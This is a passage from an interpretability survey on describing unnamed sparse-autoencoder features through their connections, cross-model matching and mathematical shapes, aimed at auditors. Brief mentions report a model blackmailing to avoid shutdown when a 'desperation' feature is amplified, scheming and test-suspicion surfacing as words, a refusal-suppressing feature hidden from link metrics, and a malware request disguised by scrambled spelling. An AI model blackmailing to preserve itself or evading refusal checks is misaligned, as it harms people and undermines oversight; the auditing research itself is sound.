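An auditor with access to the model can rerun every listed intervention, compare the numbers, and repeat the tests on random directions. The random directions matter because Korznikov and colleagues' nearly random SAE edited facts about as well as an ordinary one. If the effects hold up, the auditor knows what the feature does on those inputs at those strengths.

A random sample of contexts can miss rare effects, just as it can miss rare triggers. If ablating a feature has a particular effect in 4 percent of contexts, ablating it in 64 randomly sampled contexts would miss that effect about 7 percent of the time.

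Testing features one at a time can also miss what they do together. If two features can each produce a dangerous output without the other, removing only one leaves the output unchanged, so both will look irrelevant until someone removes them together.

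## Describing a feature by its connections to other features

A feature in a model's middle layers often acts mainly through later features, so a researcher who cannot name it can still describe it by its connections to other features. Researchers use four relations. Two features may have similar directions, both may fire on the same tokens, one may directly push the other toward firing, or one may contribute to the other's activation on a particular prompt. A feature can have different neighbors under each relation, so a description needs to state which one it uses.

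### Similar directions and joint firing

Researchers can compute the cosine similarity between two features' directions from the dictionary alone, without any text. Templeton and colleagues used it to find which features in Claude 3 Sonnet are near each other. They found features for Alcatraz and the Presidio, two other San Francisco landmarks, close to the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Features for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite were farther away, and features for tourist attractions in other regions, such as the Isle of Skye, were farther still. An unlabeled feature in the middle of this neighborhood would probably relate to places to visit around San Francisco. That description is rough, but a researcher can use it to decide what kind of passage to test next.

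Joint firing compares when two features are active. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, measure it as

joint firing = (average of f₁ × f₂) / √(average of f₁² × average of f₂²)

where f₁ and f₂ are the two features' strengths and the averages run over the tokens of a text collection. The result is 0 for features that never fire together and 1 for features whose strengths always keep the same ratio. If one feature has strengths of 2, 0, 1 and 0 on four tokens and another has 1, 0, 2 and 3, their joint firing is 1 / √(1.25 × 3.5), or about 0.48.

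Suvorikova and colleagues prove that the similarity between two features' directions can be 1 while the similarity between their activations is 0, or the reverse. Two features can share a direction but never fire on the same token, or have perpendicular directions but always fire together at equal strength.

Comparing a feature with its neighbors can also help describe it. Bricken and colleagues trained a dictionary of 512 features, one of which was for base64, a way of writing data as a string of letters and digits. A dictionary of 4,096 features had three base64 features. One preferred the letters in such strings and another the digits, but the third had no obvious rule. The researchers compared the three features' strongest examples and found that only the third feature's strings decoded to ordinary text. Someone who had looked at the third feature alone would probably have labeled it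 "base64" without noticing this difference.

### Chains and virtual weights

The model in that study has only one layer, so its features can influence one another only through the text the model writes. One feature fires on words in capitals and makes an underscore more likely. The underscore activates another feature, which makes another word in capitals more likely, and the loop produces variable names such as ARRAY_MAX_VALUE. A longer chain reproduces "FITNESS FOR A PARTICULAR PURPOSE", a stock phrase from software licenses. A feature in the middle of that chain might be hard to label by itself, but its place in the chain describes it well.

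In a model with more layers, one feature can act on another without any text in between. Besides the direction that the decoder adds, each feature in an SAE or transcoder has an encoder direction, which determines how strongly it fires on a given activation. The virtual weight from a feature s to a later feature t is the dot product of the two:

V = (decoder direction of s) · (encoder direction of t)

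If the decoder direction of s is (0.6, 0.8) and the encoder direction of t is (1, 0.5), V is 0.6 + 0.4 = 1, so each unit of strength in s adds 1 to the input of t. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) use cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature can add a different direction at every later layer. They therefore sum the decoder directions over the layers between s and t before taking the dot product.

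Virtual weights have a serious problem with interference. Millions of features share the same space, so almost every pair has some virtual weight between them, including pairs that never fire together. Ameisen and colleagues examined a feature that makes an 18-layer test model say the name of a game. Many of its largest virtual weights connected it to features that had no clear relation to games. To filter these out, they multiplied each weight by a measure of how the two features fire together, and called the result target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA):

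TWERA = V × (average of f_s × f_t) / (average of f_t)

The fraction is the average strength of s, weighting each token by the strength of t. Suppose s has a virtual weight of 3 to one feature and 0.5 to another. If s never fires with the first feature, and this average is 4 for the second, then TWERA is 0 for the first link and 2 for the second. TWERA therefore ranks the second link higher, although its virtual weight is smaller. When the researchers ranked the game feature's links by TWERA, many more of them made sense.

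TWERA gives some extremely small virtual weights high scores because the two features they connect fire together very often, so the ranking partly reflects the text instead of the network. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) point out in *Circuit Insights* that this makes TWERA sensitive to the choice of text collection.

TWERA also misses inhibition. If s reliably prevents t from firing, the two never fire together, and TWERA is zero however negative the virtual weight is. This gap matters for auditing because a feature that suppresses refusals might have no visible link to any refusal feature. A researcher can also list the most negative virtual weights, but much of that list will be interference, so they would have to steer the feature to find out which links are real.

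### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph shows how features influence one another on a single prompt. Ameisen and colleagues calculate the link from feature s to feature t as

link = f_s × w

where w is the virtual weight plus any influence that attention carries from one token to another. They hold two things fixed at the values they have on the prompt: the rescaling of activations, and the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. The input to each feature is then simply the sum of its incoming links.

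The transcoder reproduces the model's computation imperfectly, so the graph needs error nodes to make up the difference. These nodes have outgoing links but no incoming ones, and nobody can interpret them. Suppose a feature receives 4 × 0.5 = 2 from one earlier feature, 3 × (−0.2) = −0.6 from another, and 0.6 from an error node. Its total input is 2. The absolute values of the three inputs add up to 3.2, and the error node supplies 0.6 of that, or about 19 percent.

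Ameisen's team scores whole graphs in a similar way. In one representative graph, features and tokens supplied 80 percent of the input to the nodes, with influential nodes counting for more. A stricter score measures the share of influence on the output that starts at the prompt's words rather than at error nodes. For the same graph, it was 61 percent. The figures can be far worse on unusual inputs, which are often the ones that interest auditors. When someone asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to write malware and disguised the request with scrambled spelling, the model refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what had led to the refusal.

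A graph describes a substitute for the model, built from transcoder features, that may not work the way the model does. The graph is therefore a hypothesis about the model until someone tests it. Šekrst and Geld illustrate this with an experiment in which Lindsey and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph included a "Texas" feature that became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced this feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

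Tests on many pairs of features give moderate support to the graphs. Ameisen and colleagues ablated the earlier feature in each pair and measured the change in the later one. This change had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence shown in the graph. In a separate comparison, the substitute and the real model responded similarly one layer after an intervention but diverged considerably over later layers. A feature's links to the features soonest after it are therefore more reliable than a long path to the output.

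Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph cannot explain them. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches "Aunt" again, the graph links the earlier "Sally" to the prediction "Sally" but doesn't show why the model attended to that word. An unlabeled feature that works mainly by directing attention would look unimportant in such a graph.

### The two "green" features

Connections can distinguish features that look the same by every usual description. In the May 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner asked a model for the color of grass, and it answered "Green". Two of the active features, A and B, came from similar middle layers and fired on the same token. Both fired most strongly on code about the color green, and both directly promoted tokens for "green". Inhibiting B changed the answer to "Red", but inhibiting A changed nothing.

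They then used TWERA to rank the later features that Feature A and Feature B each influence. Feature A influences features for hexadecimal color codes, which represent colors on web pages as strings such as 6dbe5b. Feature B influences features for naming colors in several languages and in code, including one that makes the model output "green".

If feature A is about green as a code, inhibiting it should affect answers that are codes. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green and inhibited feature A, the answer changed from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue). This is the most convincing part of the experiment because the feature's links led to a correct prediction about a new prompt.

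A question about the color of a sapphire gave a similar result. Three features looked as though they might be about blue. Their links to other features suggested that one was about colors in general, one about red, green and blue as a group, and one about naming the color blue. Only inhibiting the last one changed the answer.

To see whether links help more generally, Goel, Kauvar and Turner collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a given prompt when they inhibited it. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates from most to least likely to be that feature, and scored each ranking as

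(rank of the correct feature − 1) / (number of candidates − 1)

A perfect ranking scores 0, and guessing averages 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Average score |
|---|---|
| Strongest examples | 0.457 |
| Strongest examples and top output tokens | 0.446 |
| Strongest examples and downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

In a group of five features, a score of 0.457 means the correct feature ranked 2.8 on average, and a score of 0.355 means it ranked 2.4. Guessing would give an average rank of 3. The links helped more than the output tokens did, but even with all three kinds of information the model was often wrong.

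The test was also very small, with only ten groups of four features. Opus ranked each group six to ten times with the candidates in different orders, but repeated rankings don't add new groups. If the rankings of a group mostly agreed, luck alone would typically shift the average score by about 0.12, which is more than the 0.076 improvement from adding downstream features. The comparison is somewhat more reliable than this suggests, because every row uses the same ten groups. The researchers also chose features whose usual descriptions looked alike, so the near-chance score in the first row doesn't show that those descriptions fail for most features.

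Researchers tested whether Claude Haiku 4.5 would blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. Of several "desperation" features, only one had connections to other features that suggested acting on desperation. It was also the only one that led to blackmail when the researchers amplified it.

### When relations cannot tell two features apart

The description of feature B was useful because its neighbors already had labels. Without any labels, relations can leave two features impossible to distinguish. Here is a small network of four features in which every arrow has a weight of 1:

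```
        ┌───→ P ───┐
   S ───┤          ├───→ T
        └───→ Q ───┘
```

Suppose P is about green and Q is about blue. A purely relational description of P, "the feature that receives a link of 1 from S and sends a link of 1 to T", describes Q equally well. Swapping P and Q leaves the diagram unchanged, so nothing in the diagram distinguishes them. Two features in a real network are unlikely to have exactly the same weights, but similar weights cause the same problem if interference is larger than the difference between the weights.

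Philosophers have debated a related problem since the 1920s. Bertrand Russell held that we can know at most the structure of the physical world, meaning the pattern of relations among things and not what the things are like in themselves. The mathematician Max Newman objected that this amounts to almost no knowledge. In logic, any set of pairs counts as a relation, so we can always define relations that give a collection of objects a particular structure, provided there are enough objects. For example, four coffee mugs labeled S, P, Q and T have the structure of the diagram under a relation defined to hold between S and P, S and Q, P and T, and Q and T. The claim that four objects have this structure under some relation is therefore true of any four objects.

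*Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!* separates two readings of this argument. On one reading, structural knowledge is limited to how many objects there are. On the other, it includes a good deal about the relations between objects but not which object is which.

Descriptions of network features avoid the version of Newman's objection about the number of objects, because they specify the relation. The claim that the virtual weight from S to P is 1 could easily be false, since its truth depends on the numbers in the network. It is less clear whether Russell's defenders can rely on a similar restriction to particular relations. Two of them, Melia and Saatsi, tried to do without one by adding phrases such as "it is physically necessary that" to structural claims, but Yudell (2010), in *Melia and Saatsi on structural realism*, argues that their solution still requires the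 restriction. Votsis, in *Is Structure Not Enough?*, defends Russell more directly, arguing that Newman never showed structural claims to be uninformative.

Specifying the relation does not distinguish P from Q, because swapping them leaves the diagram looking the same. To tell them apart, the description needs anchors, which are nodes that people can identify without using the diagram. Input and output tokens are good anchors because anyone can read them, and a feature whose label has passed careful tests can also be an anchor. If the token "grass" has a link to P and the token "sky" has a link to Q, we can identify P as the feature that "grass" activates. If the two tokens were unlabeled features instead, we could swap them along with P and Q, and the diagram would again look the same.

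In the "green" experiment, the anchors were a neighbor of feature B that makes the model say a particular word and neighbors of feature A that fire on recognizable codes. An anchor can be several steps from the feature, as long as an unbroken path connects them. In an attribution graph, however, no path that starts at an error node reaches an input token.

### Matching features across models

Relations alone can sometimes be enough to identify what a representation stands for. In *It's a (Blind) Match!*, Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025) tried to match ten classes of image, such as cats and airplanes, to their names without any paired images and words. They took the average activation for each class from a vision model and for each name from a language model, and measured the distances within each set. In both models, for example, a cat should be closer to a dog than to an airplane. They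 then searched all 3.6 million possible pairings of classes and names for the one that made the two sets of distances agree best. The best combination of models matched all ten classes correctly, and most model combinations did better than the 10 percent expected by chance.

Schnaus and colleagues found that accuracy fell as they added classes, even though they selected sets on which the two models agreed well. The accurate matches were mostly for sets of fewer than 40 classes, whereas an SAE has thousands of features. Some concepts, such as freedom of speech, may also have no counterpart in a vision model. Schnaus and colleagues add that symmetry can make several matches equally good, as with P and Q.

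Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, compared the relations among SAE features in different language models. To match features across models, they first ran the models on the same text and paired each feature with the one in the other model whose firing correlated with it most. They then compared how the paired features were arranged. For one layer of Gemma-2-2B and one of Gemma-2-9B, the paired features scored 0.70 on a measure of how well a linear map lines up the two sets of directions, compared with 0.009 for random pairs.

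The distances between features agreed much less, with a correlation of 0.195 across the two models, compared with nearly zero for random pairs. A method that used only distances, like the one for images and words, would therefore have much less information to work with. Lan and colleagues also discarded features that fired mainly on punctuation or spaces, and kept a pair only if its features shared a keyword among their top five tokens. These filters and a rule against using any feature twice typically left about a fifth of the pairs. The filters probably favor features that are easy to name, so the result is weak evidence about unlabeled ones.

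Researchers often match features across models by their activations alone. *Towards Universality* (2024) matches features this way between models with two different architectures, using a million tokens of text. Bricken and colleagues did the same for two one-layer models that differed only in their random starting values, and the median correlation between a feature and its best match was 0.72. The median for single neurons was 0.46.

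A correlation of 0.72 could mean that the two features are only loosely related, or that one of them corresponds to several features in the other dictionary. Suppose one dictionary has a single feature where the other has two, each covering half of its activity as measured by squared strength. Suvorikova and colleagues show that the joint firing of the single feature with either half is √0.5, or about 0.71, even though the pair together matches it perfectly. They therefore let a feature's activity spread over several counterparts when they compare dictionaries. A researcher who finds no good match for an unlabeled feature in another model should check whether two or more features together cover the same tokens.

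Matching features by when they fire also exposed a problem with comparing their weights. Bricken's team found two features that fire on an abbreviation for a scientific journal, with a correlation of 0.98, but whose effects on the scores of output tokens were negatively correlated. Both features strongly promote the period that comes next, and their effects differed on tokens that were already implausible there. Comparing all the weights without considering which ones mattered would have made two nearly identical features look like opposites.

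### Checking the links and the neighbors' labels

An auditor with access to the model and the dictionary can recompute direction similarities and virtual weights exactly, because neither depends on text. Joint firing and TWERA vary with the text used, so the auditor should calculate them on a different text collection and see which neighbors remain. The auditor can also rebuild an attribution graph on the same prompt and measure how much of the feature's input comes from error nodes, then ablate or steer the feature in the original model to see whether its neighbors change as the graph predicts.

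All of these checks can succeed even when the neighboring features' labels are wrong. Ameisen and colleagues found such mistakes in two-digit addition, where they could run all 10,000 problems and see when each feature fired. From ordinary examples, they had concluded that one feature fired on any sum ending in 5. It actually fired when the model added a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. If a researcher had described an earlier feature as "promotes the feature for sums ending in 5", the connection would have been real, but the researcher would have wrongly expected an effect on 7 + 8. The team expects labels to be even less reliable in areas less precise than arithmetic, such as the many kinds of refusal.

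An error in one feature's label can spread to the descriptions of features connected to it. If each neighbor's label is right 90 percent of the time and the errors are independent, a description that uses five neighbors will have all five labels right only 59 percent of the time. The errors are unlikely to be independent, though, because the same labeler usually reads the same texts. Researchers also sometimes use a feature's connections to choose its label, then use that label as evidence about the next feature. If two features get their labels from each other, the labels may agree even though both are wrong.

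Golimblevskaia and colleagues' method, WeightLens, filters out many of the errors a feature's description can inherit from its neighbors. It takes candidate tokens from earlier features that have unusually large virtual weights to the feature, runs the model on each candidate, and keeps only the tokens that activate the feature. This works for features that fire on particular tokens whatever the context, but many unlabeled features depend on context. For those, researchers can report how they tested each neighbor's label. If a neighbor's label is untested, they can refer to that neighbor by its example set instead.

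## Describing a feature in mathematics

Some features that have no everyday name have an exact mathematical description. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, one feature fires when the current line of text is roughly 35 to 55 characters long. That range has no everyday name, but the feature belongs to a family of ten that together track the number of characters since the last line break. A researcher who knows this can use a single curve to describe the whole family and predict the activation for every count.

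To find and check such a description, a researcher can:

1. Vary one quantity over a range of inputs, keep the rest of the text as constant as possible, and average the activations that share a value.
2. Look for a pattern in the averages and propose a function or shape. The usual tool is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which a set of points varies most.
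3. Fit the function to some of the values.
4. Test it on the values left out, and compare it with simpler functions and with the same function fitted to the values in shuffled order.
5. Move an activation along the fitted shape, run the rest of the model, and check that the output follows.

### Addition on a circle

The method owes much to work on modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a third. Weekdays work this way. If Monday is 0, day k sits on a circle at the angle 2πk/7, where 2π is a full turn, and its coordinates are

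(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

Wednesday is day 2. Six more days make eight steps, which is one full turn plus one step, so the answer is Tuesday. A network can find this point by multiplying and adding coordinates, because of two trigonometric identities:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

Wednesday is at (−0.223, 0.975), and a turn of six days has coordinates (0.623, −0.782). Combining them with the angle-addition identities gives about (0.62, 0.78), which is Tuesday's position.

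Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found that a small network trained on modular addition had learned to do this. It added numbers modulo 113. The network turns the inputs a and b into sines and cosines, combines them with the identities, and in effect scores each possible answer c by

score(c) = sum of cos(ω(a + b − c)) over several frequencies ω

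Every term is 1 when c is correct. One frequency would not be enough, because with ω = 2π/113 an answer that is off by one still scores 0.998. With ω = 2π × 40/113 the same wrong answer scores −0.61, so adding the two terms clearly separates it from the correct answer. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), the networks used three to eight frequencies. Nanda and colleagues confirmed the algorithm by removing individual frequencies and observing the effect.

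However, networks trained with other settings can learn a different mechanism for the same task. Researchers call the mechanism described above the "Clock" algorithm and one alternative the "Pizza" algorithm, which also uses circles but combines the numbers differently. Knowing a formula that solves a task is therefore not enough to know how a network solves it.

### Weekdays in language models

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues looked for circles in language models trained on ordinary text. They asked two open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, 49 questions of the form "Two days from Monday is". Mistral answered 31 correctly and Llama answered 29. On a similar task with 144 questions about months, Mistral answered 125 correctly and Llama answered 143.

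The team took the activation on the word for the day, reduced it to five principal components, and fitted a linear map from these to the circle. To make the model treat Monday as Friday, they computed Friday's point from the formula, put it into the activation, and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation with one from a prompt about Friday. When they tried other points in the plane, the answer depended mainly on the point's angle.

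They also found the weekday circle by grouping SAE features with similar directions, without fitting anything to the days. In layer 8 of Mistral, the plane found this way worked slightly less well than the fitted one. The logit gap between the original answer and the new one averaged −2.01, compared with −2.58 for the fitted plane, where a negative gap means that the model preferred the new answer. But when they applied each plane to layer 6, the gap was still −2.32 for the SAE plane and only 0.03 for the fitted one, apparently because the fit had picked up details specific to layer 8.

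In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared two ways to move an activation in Llama 3.1 8B from one day of the week to another. The first followed a manifold (a smooth curve or surface), in this case a closed curve through the average activations for the seven days. As the activation moved along the curve, the model's most likely answer passed through the days in order. The second followed a straight line, as ordinary steering does, and probability jumped between days that are not adjacent. The researchers also measured how far apart the model's output probabilities were for each pair of days and each pair of months. These differences correlated with distance along the curve at 0.99 for days and 0.89 for months, and with straight-line distance at 0.89 for days and 0.53 for months.

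### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how three language models add numbers from 0 to 99. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, the first principal component of the activations rose steadily with the number. A Fourier transform, which measures how strongly data repeats at each period, also showed repetition every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. They therefore modeled the activation for a number a as a weighted sum of nine functions:

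a, together with cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Each period gives a circle, and the term a stretches the circles into a helix, the shape of a coil spring. The sine with period 2 is zero for every whole number, so only eight functions contribute. On the circle with period 10, 37 has the same position as 7, 17 and 27, so this circle gives the last digit. The circle with period 2 shows that 37 is odd, and the circle with period 100 and the term a show roughly how large it is.

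To test the helix, they ran GPT-J on a sum with a first number other than *a*, replaced that number's activation with the helix's prediction for *a*, and measured the increase in the logit of the correct answer for *a*. The table gives the result for the best layer and compares the helix with three alternatives: the real activation for *a*, its first nine principal components, and a polynomial with nine terms.

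| Task | Real activation | Helix | Principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| Remainder of a ÷ 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix recovers 86 percent of the effect of the real activation, compared with 37 percent for the polynomial. The helix also does better than the top nine principal components, even though they capture as much of the activations' variance as any nine directions can, so it must capture the part of the activation that matters for addition. For multiplication by 1.5, the helix recovers only 66 percent and does worse than the principal components, so the model probably uses something else about the number for that task.

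Kantamneni and Tegmark also fitted the helix to 80 percent of the numbers and tested it on the other 20 percent, where it still beat the principal components. When they shuffled the numbers before fitting, the resulting helix had no useful effect. Removing the helix's dimensions hurt the model's addition about as much as removing the whole activation.

"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" proposes that GPT-J adds with a version of the Clock algorithm. Attention heads copy the helices for the two numbers, a and b, to the last token, middle layers combine them into a helix for a + b, and later layers turn that into an answer. The evidence for this order is good, but the researchers could not isolate the step that combines the two helices and only suspect that it uses the trigonometric identities. The model's mistakes fit the periodic description. When GPT-J gave a wrong number,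 it was off by exactly 10 about 74 percent of the time, and its scores for possible answers tended to repeat every 10 numbers.

### Character counts on a curve

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) describe the line-length features in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*. They broke ordinary prose into lines of a fixed maximum width, from 15 to 150 characters. Claude 3.5 Haiku learned each width within about three lines and then predicted the breaks correctly, although its input is tokens rather than characters laid out on a page.

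The team averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150. Six principal components held 95 percent of the variance among these averages, which formed a twisting curve. The model therefore doesn't store the count along a straight line, even though a linear fit had already explained 98.5 percent of the variance in the count (R² = 0.985). On a line, the model would need some very long activations to keep 150 counts far enough apart to tell neighbors from each other. A curve through several dimensions can keep them apart with activations that are all of similar length.

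A curve also lets the model compare the count with the line width by rotation. The token for a line break carries the width of the line it ends, on a similar curve. An attention head decides how much to attend to an earlier token by multiplying both tokens' activations by learned matrices and taking the dot product. To see how this helps, simplify both curves to circles of radius one on which each character takes up 2 degrees, and suppose the head rotates the count forward by 10 degrees, or five characters. For a count i and a width k, the dot product is

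cos(2° × (k − i − 5))

This quantity is largest when exactly five characters remain, whatever the width. The real head does something similar. Before its matrices act, the cosine similarity between the directions for counts and widths is at most about 0.25. Afterwards, it is almost 1 for pairs in which the count is slightly below the width.

In the simplified version, the head can't distinguish two remaining characters from eight, since both are three away from the peak. One of the real heads similarly couldn't distinguish 5 from 17. The model uses several heads with different rotations, and their combined output separates all the cases. Later layers represent the characters remaining and the length of the next word along perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, this boundary had a 91 percent chance of ranking a random place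 where the line should break above a random place where it shouldn't.

Interventions supported the account. In one prompt, the line had 42 characters and the next word, "aluminum", didn't fit. Replacing the activation in only the six dimensions with the average for another character count changed whether the model broke the line. Removing those dimensions had a large effect on the model's predictions only where a line break came next.

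The team also used the mechanism to create a kind of optical illusion. Some of the counting heads attend to "@@", which appears in records of code changes, where it may make sense to restart the count. Inserting "@@" into ordinary prose disrupted the model's prediction of a line break. Most of the 180 other two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect, and the line break usually remained the most likely next token.

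### How one curve becomes many nameless features

Gurnee and colleagues found the curve by examining individual features, which they obtained with a method related to the SAE. Each of the ten features peaks at a different character count, and two are active for most counts. Before testing the features on text with known line widths, the team had seen dozens that were vaguely about line breaks, and the activating examples did not make the differences between them obvious. Even a good set of examples might therefore not have revealed what the features represent, because a reader would have had to think of counting characters.

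Researchers found the same pattern earlier in networks that classify images. These networks have curve detectors, a family of features that each respond to curves within a limited range of angles and together cover all angles. The best description of a curve detector is the angle at which its response peaks and how quickly the response falls off on either side.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, described two ways an SAE can represent a manifold. A small group of features may fire everywhere on it and jointly reconstruct it (capture), or each feature may cover only one stretch (shattering). In Llama 3.1 8B they mostly found a mixture of the two, with many overlapping and partly redundant features. Among the features for calendar years, some responded to the last digit, and so fired on every tenth year, while others encoded the decade.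 A feature that fires on 1914, 1924 and 1934 looks arbitrary to someone searching for a historical theme.

To describe such features, a researcher first has to find the others in the group. Engels and colleagues grouped features by the similarity of their directions, but Bhalla and colleagues point out that features on different parts of a curve need not have similar directions. They instead used the Ising model, which physicists developed for magnets. Let s be +1 for a feature that fires and −1 for one that does not. The model gives each combination of firing features the probability

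p(s) ∝ exp(sum of J₁₂s₁s₂ over all pairs + sum of h₁s₁ over all features)

Here h₁ accounts for how often feature 1 fires overall, and J₁₂ for how features 1 and 2 affect each other's chances of firing, given the other features. Two features with a strongly positive J tend to fire together, as in capture, while two with a strongly negative J exclude each other, as the pieces of a shattered curve do.

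In a test with three features each for colors, days and temperature, J separated the three groups clearly, but direction similarity did not. Nine features are too few to settle which method is better. When applied to a whole dictionary, the method also found a previously undescribed manifold that tracks the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. Bhalla and colleagues still consider this kind of regrouping unreliable because many features respond to more than one thing.

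Other methods look for curved clusters directly in the activations, without using the features. In *Beyond Linear Concepts*, Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026) did this for nine models, and their clusters covered a median of about 45 percent of tokens. Such clusters come without equations, so they are only a starting point for a mathematical description.

### When a neat shape misleads

PCA can produce a circle from data that contains only similarity between neighbors. Suppose the activations for the seven days of the week all have length 1, adjacent days have a dot product of 0.5, and all other pairs have a dot product of 0. The first two principal components of the mean-centered activations place the days in order at the corners of a regular heptagon and account for 65 percent of the variance. The next two components are waves with twice the frequency. Quantities that don't repeat, such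 as age, give a similar result. Often the first component rises steadily, the second is U-shaped, and later ones are faster waves.

Gurnee and colleagues saw ripples of this kind in a simulation that involved no language. They placed 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions and had each point attract its nearest neighbors and repel the rest. The points settled into a rippling curve. A wave in a PCA plot is therefore weak evidence that the model computes with waves. Fourier analysis can also produce artifacts. Kantamneni and Tegmark found the period of 2 when they analyzed 360 numbers but not when they analyzed 361, because a Fourier transform of an odd number of points has no component with a period of exactly 2. They kept that period because it improved the interventions.

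Almost any shape can be fitted to a few points. The average activations for the seven days usually span six dimensions, and a linear map from all six could place the days on a circle in any order, including alphabetical. A map that uses only five of the six will still typically fit about five-sixths of the variance for an arbitrary order. Finding the days in calendar order in the first two principal components, before any fitting, is stronger evidence, because only one of the 360 possible circular orders is correct. But as the heptagon shows, even this may reflect only that neighboring days have similar activations.

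The fitted curve also passes through places where there are no data. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested whether the stretches between weekdays represent anything in Llama-3.1-8B. They moved activations along the ring at a steady pace in layer 2, near the start of the model. The output barely changed near each day and changed abruptly in between. In layer 28, near the end, the change was smoother, which agrees with what Wurgaft and colleagues had found. This close to the output, a blend of two days fairly directly produces a blend of two answers, so smooth steering there is weak evidence about the representation in earlier layers.

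Engels and colleagues suggested that the ring might represent time continuously, because "very early on Monday" lies slightly toward Sunday and "very late on Monday" toward Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues reproduced these shifts but found that phrases about the weather caused shifts of similar size. When they steered the model on sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large push in a direction outside the ring changed it by one to two hours. Uncertainty about the day moved activations toward the center of the ring, along the line for one of the two candidate days, rather than into the gaps between days.

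"Seven positions arranged in a circle" is therefore a more accurate description than "a circular variable", at least for this model. The result may not extend to character counts or colors, because weekdays are inherently discrete.

A fit can also be accurate and causally relevant without describing the computation. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay et al., 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B answers calendar questions by adding numbers, rather than by rotating around the circle as the calculation that took Wednesday to Tuesday suggests. To find the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February.

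They showed this by copying parts of activations between prompts. When they copied the sum from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they copied from questions about months into addition problems, the model gave the expected sum in over 60 percent of cases (counting answers too high by exactly 100 as correct) and never named a month. The same 28 neurons in one layer perform the addition for plain numbers, months, weekdays and hours, and they use periods such as 2, 5 and 10, not 7 or 12. Steering along these periods also changed the answers to calendar questions, but only at ten times the natural strength, so other parts of the activation probably matter too.

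This is consistent with the interventions by Engels and colleagues, who changed the day in the question. Their result shows that the models read the day from the circle. It doesn't show what the models then do with the day, since rotation and ordinary addition would give the same answer.

### What an auditor can verify

A mathematical description gives an auditor more to check than most other kinds of description. The auditor can recompute the fit, measure how much it leaves unexplained, and repeat the interventions. A formula also predicts the activation for every value in its range, so the auditor can test it on values the researcher never tried, and a single clear failure counts against it.

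The description should state the range of inputs it covers. In GPT-J, the first principal component jumps at 100, apparently because the model represents three-digit numbers differently, so the helix for 0 to 99 may not work for larger numbers. The description should also state which part of the computation the researcher tested. For weekdays, it could report that the model reads the day from a circle and that the later steps are unknown.

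Researchers have described few safety-relevant features this way. The first step requires a quantity that the researcher can vary and measure. A short program can count the characters in a line, but nobody has a formula for how deceptive a sentence is. Gurnee and colleagues write that the geometric approach is straightforward for known continuous variables but hard to apply to concepts that are difficult to measure on a numerical scale. In their own study, they relied on ordinary features for the parts of the computation that involve meaning. The method is also slow, and the right function for one task may be useless for another. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) points out that Fourier transforms, which explain modular addition well, are specific to that task.

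Most of the safety-relevant contents that researchers have found so far have been linked to words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives line length as an example of low-level bookkeeping, while a model's scheming and its suspicion that it was being tested appeared through the Jacobian lens as words such as "leverage", "manipulation" and "fake".

Quantities that come in degrees are the best candidates for a mathematical description. Bhalla and colleagues' method recovered manifolds for both scientific uncertainty and political bias. A researcher could similarly vary how much evidence a prompt gives that it is a test, and check whether the activations follow a curve. If they do, the curve might show how strongly the model represents that it is being tested, but not whether this representation changes its behavior.

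## Coining a new word for a concept

A researcher who has described a feature by its examples, effects, connections or formula can coin a word for it to avoid repeating the whole description. People do this in ordinary language when a concept comes up often enough, as with "doomscrolling". In work on language models, a neologism usually means a new token that researchers add to a model's vocabulary and train to stand for a concept.

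### The case for new words

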